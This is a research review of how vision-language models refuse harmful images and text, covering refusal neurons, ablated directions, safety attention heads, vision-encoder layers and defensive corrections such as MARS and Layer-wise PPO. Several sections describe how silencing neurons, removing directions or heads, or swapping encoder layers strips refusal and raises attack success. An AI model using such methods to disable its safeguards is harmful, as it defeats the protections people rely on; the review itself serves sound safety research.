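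InternVL3.5 doesn't fit this pattern. Uncentred steering made it refuse 63.9% of safe pictures, compared with 14.8% for Qwen3-VL, so its activations seem to lean towards refusal at least as strongly as Qwen3-VL's. But the blank image that Li and colleagues attached to harmful typed requests barely changed its refusal rate. The comparison is limited because the two tests used different requests and MARS steers different layers in the two models, but it doesn't support predicting the blank image's effect from how strongly a model's activations lean towards refusal.

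The sign of the effect can vary even within one model. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same 100 harmful requests in four disguised forms and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a blank canvas. The canvas lowered attack success for three of the forms, and two of those drops, of 10 and 12 points, were statistically significant. It raised attack success for the fourth form by 10 points, just short of significance (p = 0.052).

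## Do the language layers have a separate safety mechanism for images?

Researchers haven't found a separate safety mechanism for images. Li and colleagues, who ran the ten-model refusal test, located dozens of neurons in each model that support refusal of harmful text, but almost none for harmful pictures. Refusal of pictures depends partly on the neurons they found with text. However, their search could have missed a mechanism spread over many neurons. They also claim that image safety takes 50 or more directions, but their data provide only weak support for this.

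### Searching for refusal neurons

A neuron in this study is a single number inside a layer's attention step or feed-forward step (the MLP in the equations for a layer), read at the last input token. Each model has about a million neurons, too many to silence one by one, so Li and colleagues first filtered them with linear probes. They trained the probes to separate harmful requests the model had refused from safe requests it had answered, and discarded all other requests. Labelling requests by the model's behaviour was meant to stop the probes from just recognising weapons, but a probe could still rely on content because every refused example was harmful and every answered one was safe. The filter left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the researchers tested the top 500 for a causal effect.

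To test a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average on safe inputs, which simulates a safe-looking request for that neuron alone. (Setting it to zero could give it a value it never normally takes.) They then added up the probability that the model gave to the opening tokens of 17 stock refusal phrases, and averaged the drop in this sum, ΔP, over 250 harmful requests. Disturbing any neuron might change the output a little, so they did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool and computed

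Z = (ΔP − μ_control) / σ_control

where μ_control and σ_control are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' drops. If a candidate lowers the refusal probability by 0.03, and the controls lower it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005, then Z = 5.6. The researchers confirmed a neuron only if its drop remained significant after a correction for testing many neurons at once.

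One pass of this search would miss backup neurons, which drive refusal only when the neurons that normally do so are silenced. Silencing a backup in the intact model has no effect, so its contribution can be measured only after those other neurons are silenced. Li and colleagues therefore silenced all the neurons they had confirmed, repeated the whole search, and then did so once more. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in the three rounds, and across the ten models they found only 38% to 78% of the total in the first round. Some of the neurons found later may not be backups, since the limit of 500 candidates could have kept them from being tested in the first round.

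### Many neurons for text, few for images

The text search used 900 harmful requests and 900 ordinary instructions. For images, the researchers paired 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures with the same neutral request, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. The image search also covered one more part of the feed-forward step, which gave it a better chance of finding something.

It found 0 to 9 image neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 text neurons. The text neurons were concentrated in the middle layers, mostly in the feed-forward gates, which control how much of each computed value passes on. The 40 image neurons across all ten models did not appear at a consistent depth.

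The table shows how refusal changed, in percentage points, when the researchers silenced each set. The harmful-text figures are averages over eight image conditions, including one with no image.

| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Harmful text: text set silenced | Image set silenced | Harmful picture, neutral request: text set silenced | Image set silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
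| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
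| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |

Silencing the text set cut refusal of harmful text by 43 points on average and refusal of harmful pictures by about 20. It did little general damage, as scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, moved by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. Neurons found without any pictures therefore contribute to the refusal of pictures. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing them reduced refusal of pictures far more than refusal of typed requests. In GLM-4.1V, it had no effect on refusal of pictures because the model refused only 10% of them to begin with.

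However, much refusal remains after the text set is silenced. Average refusal of pictures falls from about 65% to 46%, and refusal of harmful text falls from about 92% to 49%, so both must also depend on something the search didn't find.

Silencing the image set had no consistent effect, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised the refusal rate for pictures from 56% to 80%. The effects of the two sets differ partly because of their sizes, since silencing 105 neurons should do more than silencing one.

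Some of the text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The search favours such neurons because it scores them by the opening tokens of stock refusal phrases. On Do-Not-Answer, a separate set of harmful questions, silencing the text set in Qwen3.5-9B removed stock phrases from 30.5% of the answers, but refusals as labelled by a judge model fell by only 7.5 points. The decision itself changed in other cases, such as GLM-4.1V, where judged refusals fell by more than stock phrases did on the 472 harmful requests of the ten-model test. The table uses the judge's labels, so a reworded refusal doesn't count there as a harmful answer.

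The same scoring could miss image neurons. If a model describes a picture before refusing it, its first token isn't one of the stock refusal openings, so silencing a neuron that contributes to that refusal would barely change the score.

### One neuron and one collection of pictures

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found a single image neuron. Silencing it reduced refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection but had no effect on the separate evaluation set. Silencing all 105 of the model's text neurons reduced refusal of held-out text by only 21 points. Across the eight models with image neurons, the median drop was 17 points on held-out pictures, and no model's drop exceeded 6.3 points on the evaluation set.

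Li and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to surface features of the collection, such as recurring visual patterns. That is plausible, but it also means that refusal of these pictures was concentrated in a few neurons, and in Qwen2.5-VL much of it depended on one. A model might have many narrow mechanisms, each for a type of picture, and a search on one collection would find only the few that apply to it.

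One dataset, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also tested only the language layers, so they would have missed a mechanism in the vision encoder or the projector. Gemma-4-31B is the hardest case to explain, because it refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures by the phrase count, yet none of its neurons passed the test.

### Does image safety need 50 directions?

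A mechanism spread over many neurons might still lie along a few directions, so Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations. They used generalised eigenvalue decomposition to rank directions by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs, then removed the top k at one layer.

They report that the effect on text levels off at about five directions, while the effect on images keeps growing up to 50. Their comparison with random directions on Qwen2.5-VL-7B changes how to interpret this result. The figures below are changes in refusal, in points, and the net columns subtract the random effect from the measured one.

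| Directions removed (k) | Text: measured | Random | Net | Images: measured | Random | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The net image effect is −25 points for one direction (k = 1) and −28 for fifty (k = 50), and it goes up and down in between with no clear trend. Li and colleagues write that the effect deepens from −22 to −28, but they compare k = 5 with k = 50 and leave out k = 1. In this model, a single direction accounts for nearly all the refusal of pictures that the method can remove. The result resembles the single image neuron more than a diffuse mechanism.

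The text columns don't show that text safety is compact, either. The net effect never exceeds 5 points at these sizes, so the method barely changed text refusal. An effect that levels off near zero is weak evidence of how many directions text refusal uses. Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusal in text models by removing one direction at every layer. If a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can write the same signal again.

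The appendix covers four more models, with k = 5 and k = 50 only and no random directions.

| Change in refusal (points) | Text: k = 5 | k = 50 | Images: k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −7 | −9 | −7 | −42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2 | −7 | −4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −3 | −8 | −13 | −22 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −48 | −52 | not measured | not measured |

The image effect grows by 9 to 35 points in the three Qwen3-VL models. In Qwen2.5-VL, the effect of random directions alone grew by 14 points over the same range, so the growth in the 8B and 32B models could be mostly damage that random directions would also cause. The 35-point growth in Qwen3-VL-2B is harder to explain this way and is the best evidence for an image mechanism that spans many directions. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the text effect grew by a larger factor than the image effect. Five directions clearly capture refusal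 of text only in GLM-4.1V, but it refused too few pictures for a comparison.

Refusals of pictures must be fragile, because even random directions weaken them considerably. Fifty random directions, out of thousands, lowered refusal by 25 points in Qwen2.5-VL. These experiments counted stock phrases instead of using the judge, so part of that drop may again be a change of wording. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate how many directions image safety needs from how many pictures need in general. Pictures may vary in more ways than typed requests do.

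*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* uses the same decomposition in a different test. The researchers computed one set of 256 harmful directions from image tokens and another from text tokens, then removed both from the feed-forward outputs of middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, this lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 36.3% to 8.7%. Removing only the image set lowered it to 17.5%, and removing only the text set lowered it to 26.7%. On JailBreakV, which includes many text-based attacks, removing the text set was more effective, with attack success at 10.7% compared with 14.3% for the image set. Removing random directions had almost no effect on either benchmark.

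The two sets of directions evidently aren't interchangeable, which could mean that the model has separate safety mechanisms for text and images. But the image directions came from comparing attack pictures, including drawn instructions and pictures with adversarial noise, with ordinary photographs. They may represent what attack pictures look like, and removing that information would help whether or not the model has a mechanism for refusing those pictures.

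### Safety-related attention heads

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention step, each separately determining which earlier tokens to gather information from. The neuron search covered the attention step, but it examined only single coordinates of the heads' combined output, so it could miss a head that writes a little to many coordinates.

Wang and colleagues eliminated most refusals in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 by removing five attention heads. Their test requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs requests with pictures, so refusal of such requests was concentrated in a few heads in those models. The most important heads were mostly in the earlier layers, but the scoring method may favour early heads because removing one can affect more layers after it.

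Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. With 10% of the data for training, the probes on more than half of the heads could tell malicious inputs from safe ones over 80% of the time, and these heads occurred throughout the layers. With about two training examples, only the probes on a small group of heads still could, and the researchers call these safety heads. Silencing 32 of them lowered the refusal rate by about 15% and left general ability almost unchanged.

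They also counted fewer safety heads when LLaVA-1.5 received an image than when it received only malicious text, and more after safety training with images. They suggest that images weaken refusal by disabling some of these heads. But the counts depend on how easily a probe can separate the data. A probe on the vision encoder alone separated the MM-SafetyBench inputs about 93% of the time, so the probes behind the counts may have learned what the pictures look like.

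Two studies of text-only models help to explain why the reported depths differ.

| | How the researchers select heads | Where the heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Removal shifts the final activations for refused requests | Mostly earlier layers |
| Zheng and colleagues | Output separates malicious from safe inputs | Throughout the layers, with ample training data |
| *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) | Head attends to an empty reasoning section before the answer | Mostly lower layers |
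| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) | Output points along a direction common to different refusals | Last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, 12% to 60% of the way up in Gemma |

Heads that read the input tend to appear early, and heads that write the refusal direction late, at least in Llama and Qwen. Reading and writing are probably different steps in one process, so the depths don't contradict each other. Neither depth can be compared directly with the middle-layer gates of Li and colleagues. In the middle layers, the feed-forward step seems to matter more than attention. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* reports that bypassing the feed-forward step in layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision raised attack success much more than making attention uniform there.

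### Do text and image evidence reach the verdict at the same depth?

If images had their own safety mechanism throughout the language layers, the verdict could form at a different depth for images than for text. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* tested this with its pairs of edited pictures and with pairs in which one word of the question changes the answer, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing. For each kind of pair, the researchers recorded the first layer at which copying the last-token activation from the safe version into the unsafe one moved the verdict, on average, more than halfway to safe.

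| | Layers in the model | Word changed | Picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The depths are nearly identical in all three models. This fits what Nikankin and colleagues found: text and image versions of a task use different components for the content but share more components at the final token. The experiments cover only 15 to 36 pairs per model and kind of change, and they measure yes-or-no verdicts rather than refusals.

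The models also did worse on the picture pairs than on the word pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged both versions correctly in 43 of 57 word pairs but only 25 of 60 picture pairs. A shared last stage may therefore receive poorer evidence from pictures, although the picture pairs may have been harder.

Equal depth doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. The researchers could also change a verdict by adding a direction computed from other pairs, but they computed separate directions for word pairs and picture pairs. Adding the word-pair direction to the picture pairs at these layers would test whether the two kinds of evidence produce the same signal.

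## Does depth inside the vision encoder matter too?

Depth inside the vision encoder seems to matter, though the evidence is thinner than for the language layers. Some models refuse fewer harmful typed requests when their image features come from an encoder layer their training didn't use, and extra training on those features restores part of the lost refusal. In Qwen3-VL-4B, changing activations inside the encoder can change refusal a lot, but usually for safe and unsafe pictures alike.

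### One layer out of many

A vision encoder is a stack of layers, like the language model. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24, and the projector receives the output of the second-to-last. Developers train the projector and the language model only on image features from that layer.

According to *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), most developers choose which vision encoder layer to use by rule of thumb. Late layers were essential for reading text in images, but early and middle layers did much better on counting and locating objects, and a simple combination of layers from different depths improved results on 9 of 10 datasets. Developers therefore have good reasons to switch layers, but safety training done with one layer may not carry over to another.

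In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested whether encoder depth affects refusal in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They paired harmful typed requests with harmless images and took the image features from encoder layers other than the default. The models gave more harmful answers, although the typed words and the language model's weights were the same. They argue that these features, combined with the text, produce inputs unlike any in the model's safety training. Ordinary users can't change the layer, so the finding mainly concerns developers who redesign a model or skip encoder layers to save computation.

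### Training on each layer's features

Their correction, Layer-wise PPO, retrains the language model on the features of a chosen encoder layer. The encoder and the projector stay fixed. Training starts with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Bachu and colleagues built it from GPT-2 and trained it on 160,000 prompts for which people had marked one response as better than another. The language model then answers harmful requests paired with harmless images, and its reward for an answer y to a typed request x is

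R = r(x, y) − η · KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the KL term measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. This penalty, with strength η, discourages changes that would damage the model's general ability.

Next, the method estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the answer did than expected, and computes the ratio K:

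K = π_new(y | P(eₗ), text) / π_old(y | P(eₗ), text)

where π is the probability that the model gives the answer, eₗ is the image's features at encoder layer l, and P is the projector. The loss is

max( −K·A, −clip(K, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip keeps K within the given range. Suppose A = 2, ε = 0.2 and K = 1.5. The two terms are −3.0 and −2.4, so the loss is −2.4, the same as at K = 1.2. Raising the answer's probability further gains nothing, which keeps each update small. All of this is standard PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, except that eₗ replaces the features of the default layer.

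The table shows LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate before and after this training, averaged over groups of encoder layers. The custom set combines 10 harmful requests with 10 images. The AdvBench set pairs harmful requests from that benchmark with ordinary photographs. The red-team set is a held-out part of the collection that the training requests came from.

| Attack success, before → after (%) | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
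|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team set, Llama Guard | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 |
| Custom set, Llama Guard | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 |
| Custom set, human raters | 29.5 → 17.5 | 55.1 → 20.0 | 66.0 → 12.7 |
| AdvBench set, Llama Guard | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 |
| AdvBench set, human raters | 39.7 → 26.9 | 83.3 → 16.7 | 64.4 → 9.9 |

The rate fell in every comparison. As measured by Llama Guard, it fell by an average of 40 points on the red-team set but only 20 to 27 points on the other two, so part of the gain may depend on the style of the training requests.

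Llama Guard gives the highest rates of unsafe answers for the first eight layers, while the three human raters gave those layers the lowest. The human figures are more plausible. On the photograph questions in VQA-v2, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 25% correctly with features from layers 1 to 8, compared with 74% for layers 17 to 24. Bachu and colleagues note that the early layers sometimes led to incoherent answers, and that Llama Guard once labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. The human ratings also make the training look more effective, with an average drop on the custom set from 50% to 17%. But each rater judged only 200 answers, which leaves few for any one layer.

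The side effects were small. VQA-v2 accuracy changed by less than one point in each group of layers, and refusals on 150 harmless XSTest questions paired with photographs fell from 4.7% to 4.0%. For comparison, the researchers also tried fine-tuning on example answers, which reduced Llama Guard's average on the custom set from 64.6% to 55.1%. Layer-wise PPO reduced it to 38.0%.

These results don't show how much the layer-wise part of the training contributes. The training teaches the model to refuse harmful typed requests accompanied by a harmless picture, which might improve refusal whichever layer supplies the features. Training on the default layer and testing on the others would separate the two effects. The average for layers 17–24 also includes the default layer, so the table doesn't show how much refusal the model lost by using other layers.

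The method handles one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues expect that training for all layers at once could weaken the protection for each, and they leave it to future work. They extend a proof from the PPO literature to argue that their method reduces the weakness at the chosen layer. The proof concerns the expected reward, so any guarantee about harmful answers depends on how accurately the reward model scores them.

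### Angles between safe and unsafe pictures

Training the language model takes the encoder's output as given. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, instead changed activations inside the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B to test whether any encoder layer controls refusal.

They first ran 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples through the model and pooled each example's activations into one vector per layer. They then measured the angles between pairs of vectors and averaged them by type of pair:

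d₁ = mean angle(safe, unsafe) − mean angle(safe, safe)

d₂ = mean angle(safe, unsafe) − mean angle(unsafe, unsafe)

If the average angle is 30° between two safe examples, 34° between two unsafe ones, and 38° between a safe and an unsafe one, then d₁ = 38° − 30° = 8° and d₂ = 38° − 34° = 4°. Karamat and colleagues treat a layer as a candidate for safety processing when both differences are consistently positive. In the language layers, the differences were largest early on and generally shrank with depth. The pattern in the vision encoder was less regular, and they picked out layers 7–10 and 18–22.

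They repeated only this measurement on a second model, InternVL2.5-4B, and found a broadly similar pattern at different depths. In that model's encoder, d₂ started out negative, meaning unsafe pictures differed more from one another than from safe ones. The researchers changed activations only in Qwen3-VL-4B, so the similar geometry doesn't show that InternVL2.5-4B's layers affect its refusals.

### Scaling the activations

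The first intervention multiplied all the activations in a group of layers by a constant. The test images came from UnsafeBench, which contains unsafe images and safe ones that are hard to tell apart. The columns after the first two show the refusal rate for each multiplier.

| Layers scaled | Pictures refused (%) | × 0.85 | × 0.90 | No change | × 1.15 | × 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 7–10 | Unsafe | 100 | 95 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
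| Encoder 7–10 | Safe | 99 | 89 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Encoder 18–22 | Unsafe | 79 | 94 | 72 | 96 | 88 |
| Encoder 18–22 | Safe | 43 | 72 | 26 | 91 | 89 |
| Language layers | Unsafe | 37 | 80 | 72 | 97 | 98 |
| Language layers | Safe | 8 | 49 | 26 | 77 | 98 |

The unchanged model refused unsafe pictures 46 percentage points more often than safe ones. Every scaling that noticeably changed refusal narrowed this gap, in several cases to almost nothing. In a separate test on ordinary web photographs, the unchanged model refused none, but a multiplier of 0.85 or 0.90 at layers 7–10 made it refuse all of them.

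At layers 18–22, both shrinking and enlarging the activations raised refusal. If these activations controlled safety, the two changes should have had opposite effects, so the model may just refuse more when its image features are distorted. Bachu and colleagues found that unfamiliar features weakened refusal in other models. But their harmful content was typed, and Qwen3-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in how it responds to blank images.

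Karamat and colleagues found no change in accuracy on 100 text-only MMLU questions. This result was inevitable for the encoder layers, because the encoder doesn't run without an image.

### Separation without control

In the second intervention, the researchers steered along each layer's difference of means, unsafe minus safe, scaled to length 1 (ê). They used the same proportional formula as D'Incà and colleagues, here on the image tokens inside the encoder, which multiplies a token's existing component along ê by 1 + α. With α = 4, a component of 2 becomes 10 and a component of −2 becomes −10, so the same setting moves some tokens towards "unsafe" and others away from it. An α below −1 reverses the component's sign. The table shows the results of steering all image tokens.

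| α | Component multiplied by | Layers 7–10: unsafe refused (%) | Safe refused (%) | Layers 18–20: unsafe refused (%) | Safe refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | 96 | 88 | 84 | 20 |
| −2 | −1 | 82 | 30 | 82 | 26 |
| 0 | 1 | 84 | 32 | 84 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84 | 24 | 82 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 94 | 60 | 82 | 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 | 44 | 84 | 38 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 66 |

At layer 20, safe and unsafe examples separated clearly along ê, yet steering layers 18–20 left refusal of unsafe pictures between 80% and 84%. Karamat and colleagues conclude that a layer can separate two classes without controlling the behaviour, as probing studies of language models had already suggested. This would be unusual, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) both report that better separation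 generally goes with stronger steering effects.

But steering at layers 18–20 did change refusal of safe pictures, which rose fairly steadily from 20% at α = −4 to 66% at α = 4. At α = −4, the model refused 12 points fewer safe pictures without refusing fewer unsafe ones. The direction therefore has some influence at these layers, though not on the pictures where the researchers looked for it.

The separation may also be overstated. Karamat and colleagues list held-out tests as future work, so they may have measured it on the same examples they used to define ê. Even two random groups of 100 examples from one population, with each example described by 1,024 independent numbers, would have averages about √(1024 × 2/100) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations apart along the line between them. Real activations vary in far fewer independent ways, so less separation would arise by chance, but measuring the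 real separation requires new examples.

Layers 7–10 have the opposite problem, with large effects that are hard to interpret. As α rises from 0 to 4, refusal of unsafe pictures rises from 84% to 94%, then falls to 70% and 6%. Refusal of safe pictures rises and falls with it. Setting α = −2, which reverses every component without changing its size, had almost no effect, but the reversals might have cancelled out if the researchers steered all four layers in sequence.

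Steering by the same amount along random directions would show whether the effect depends on ê or whether any large disturbance would produce it, but Karamat and colleagues report no such control. In the language layers of Qwen2.5-VL, removing random directions considerably weakened refusal of pictures.

The steering experiment also seems to have used a small sample. All its refusal rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 pictures per class. The rise from 84% to 94% would then be a net change of five pictures. Even if only those five changed, the probability that they would all change in the same direction by chance is about 0.06. The fall to 6% is far too large to be due to chance. The unchanged model refused 72% of unsafe pictures in the scaling experiment and 84% in this one, and Karamat and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't describe the typed prompt or how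 they identified refusals.

### The missing summary token

Karamat and colleagues also tried steering only the first 10 patch tokens and the CLS token, which in encoders such as CLIP is an extra token that collects information about the whole image. This hardly changed refusal, so they infer that the effect is spread across the image tokens rather than concentrated in the CLS token.

The encoder of Qwen3-VL probably has no CLS token. Qwen built it on SigLIP 2, and both *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) and *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) note that SigLIP 2 has none. SigLIP 2 summarises an image with a separate attention step after the last layer. If so, the token at the first position is an ordinary patch, and the experiment steered 11 patches near one edge of the picture. A small effect is unsurprising for such a small area. The plot of "CLS"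 activations at layer 20 would also show a single patch, although by that depth a patch can contain information from the whole image.

The design of Qwen3-VL-4B suggests another reason why late steering might do little. According to Du and colleagues, its language model receives features from encoder layers 5, 11, 17 and the last one. If both studies number the layers in the same way, steering at layers 18–20 changes only the last of these four inputs, while steering at 7–10 changes three. However, the last input seems to matter most. In Du and colleagues' recolouring test, editing only the final-layer features shifted the 4B model's answers by a net 69 points relative to answers about an unchanged object, while editing the other three inputs had almost no effect. The test used questions about colour, so the same swap would need to be done with safe and unsafe pictures to show which input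 determines refusal.

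## Which layers should a correction change, and what does it gain and cost?

Corrections that include the middle language layers have worked best in most tests, but no single layer suits every model. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5, one correction reduced attack success from 85% to 12% and barely affected general ability, while another left the model unable to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. The teams that ran these tests had each developed one of the competing methods, so the rankings are less reliable than the general finding that a correction can restore refusal.

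### Where the methods act

The five run-time methods described so far change very different parts of the model.

| Method | Language layers changed | Depth in the model | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | All 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0–100% | Last input token |
| ShiftDC | 10 to 31 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B (example run in its code) | 31–97% | Last input token |
| VLM-Guard | Selected layers, taken from InferAligner | Not stated | Last input token |
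| JRS-Rem | Every layer where the image's shift exceeds a threshold | Varies, mostly middle and late | Last input token |
| MARS | One, between 22 and 26 depending on the model | 64% in Qwen3-VL 8B (layer 23 of 36) | All |

CMRM worked best on all layers in its developers' tests, but MARS fails when it acts on all of them. D'Incà and colleagues compared steering at one chosen layer with steering everywhere:

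| | Unsafe pictures refused (%): no steering | One layer | All layers | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%): no steering | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.8 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 17.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.6 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 18.0 |

Steering all layers removed the safety gain in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. It also halved InternVL3.5's accuracy on the exam questions and lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy to about 18%. Gemma 3 refused almost nothing, but its answers also got worse, so it was probably producing broken text, which counts as compliance when refusals are detected by matching a list of phrases.

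The running sum helps explain the failure, because each layer passes its total on, so changes at successive layers add up. In the earlier MARS example, the unsafe picture's centred activation was (1, 1), the refused average was (4, 5), and one step moved the activation to (6, 1). Suppose the next layers have the same averages and add nothing. The activation is now 4.5 away from the refused average, so the second step moves it to 10.5 along the refusal direction. The third moves it to 18.1 and the fourth to 32.7. MARS sets the size of each step by the distance to the nearer average, so the steps grow once an activation has overshot.

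Methods that subtract the image's effect can have a similar problem. Suppose an image adds 3 along some direction at the first layer and nothing afterwards, so the shift is still 3 at every later layer. If a method measures the shifts in a single uncorrected run and subtracts them at all 32 layers, it removes 96 in total instead of 3. Remeasuring the shift after each correction would avoid this. The formulas for CMRM and JRS-Rem are consistent with either procedure.

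### Choosing a layer from text alone

D'Incà and colleagues wanted to choose the layer without testing each one on harmful pictures, so they score every layer using only text prompts. These are the prompts that produced the refusal direction and a validation set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

The first score, direction consistency, is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the direction computed from the validation prompts. A high value means that the direction doesn't depend much on the particular prompts. The second score, separability, assigns each validation prompt to the nearer of two averages, one for harmful and one for harmless prompts, and records the share of correct assignments. The third, the safe text margin, is

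S_margin = b − mean of (h·r̂) over the harmless validation prompts

where b is the midpoint between the refused and answered averages along the refusal direction. In the two-coordinate example that introduced the direction, the midpoint was 3.9. If the harmless validation prompts averaged 1.4, the margin would be 2.5. A large margin means that ordinary requests lie well on the answering side, so steering is less likely to make the model refuse them.

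The researchers rescale each score so that its lowest value across the layers becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. They then add the three and take the layer with the highest total. With made-up numbers for three layers:

| Layer | Consistency | Separability | Margin | After rescaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2 | 1, 1, 0.25 | 2.25 |
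| 30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.67, 1, 1 | 2.67 |

Layer 30 scores highest because of its margin, although its direction is less consistent than that of layer 20. The score does not divide the margin by the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth, so it may favour late layers.

Of the three scores used to select a layer, the margin mattered least. Leaving it out changed the result only for Molmo2, which then refused 57.7% of unsafe pictures instead of 68.1%. Without separability, Molmo2 refused only 12.3% of unsafe pictures, and InternVL3.5 refused 32.8% of safe ones, up from 10.3%. Without consistency, Gemma 3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. In the two Qwen models, any two of the scores selected the same layer as all three.

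MARS selected layer 26 in Gemma 3, 23 in Qwen3-VL and 25 in InternVL3.5. Plain steering produced the most refusals of unsafe pictures at different layers (31, 16 and 19, respectively). The difference may be an advantage, since steering at the layers with the most refusals could also make the models refuse safe pictures.

### Do the layer tests agree?

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* used three tests that suggest where a correction should act. The blocking test pointed to layers 12–14 of Qwen2.5-VL and 16–18 of LLaVA-OneVision, about halfway through each model. The researchers also ran 500 attack prompts and 500 ordinary questions through LLaVA-OneVision and measured how clearly the two groups separated at each layer. All three separation measures rose at layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined.

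The two results match, but the second is weaker than it looks. Its attack prompts came from JailBreakV and its ordinary questions from MM-Vet, so the two groups differ in style and length as well as harmfulness. Layer 17 may therefore be where the model best separates the two benchmarks, rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The third test applied the researchers' own correction, CARE, to different parts of the model and compared the average attack success rates.

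| Layers corrected | LLaVA-OneVision | Attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-VL | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1–12 | 26.8 | 1–9 | 12.1 |
| Middle | 16–24 | 21.7 | 10–18 | 11.5 |
| Late | 25–35 | 23.8 | 19–26 | 13.8 |

Correcting the middle layers worked best in both models, and the researchers say this agrees precisely with their blocking tests. But the middle layers beat the next-best region by only 2.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 0.6 in Qwen2.5-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL, correcting the early layers also worked better than correcting the late ones.

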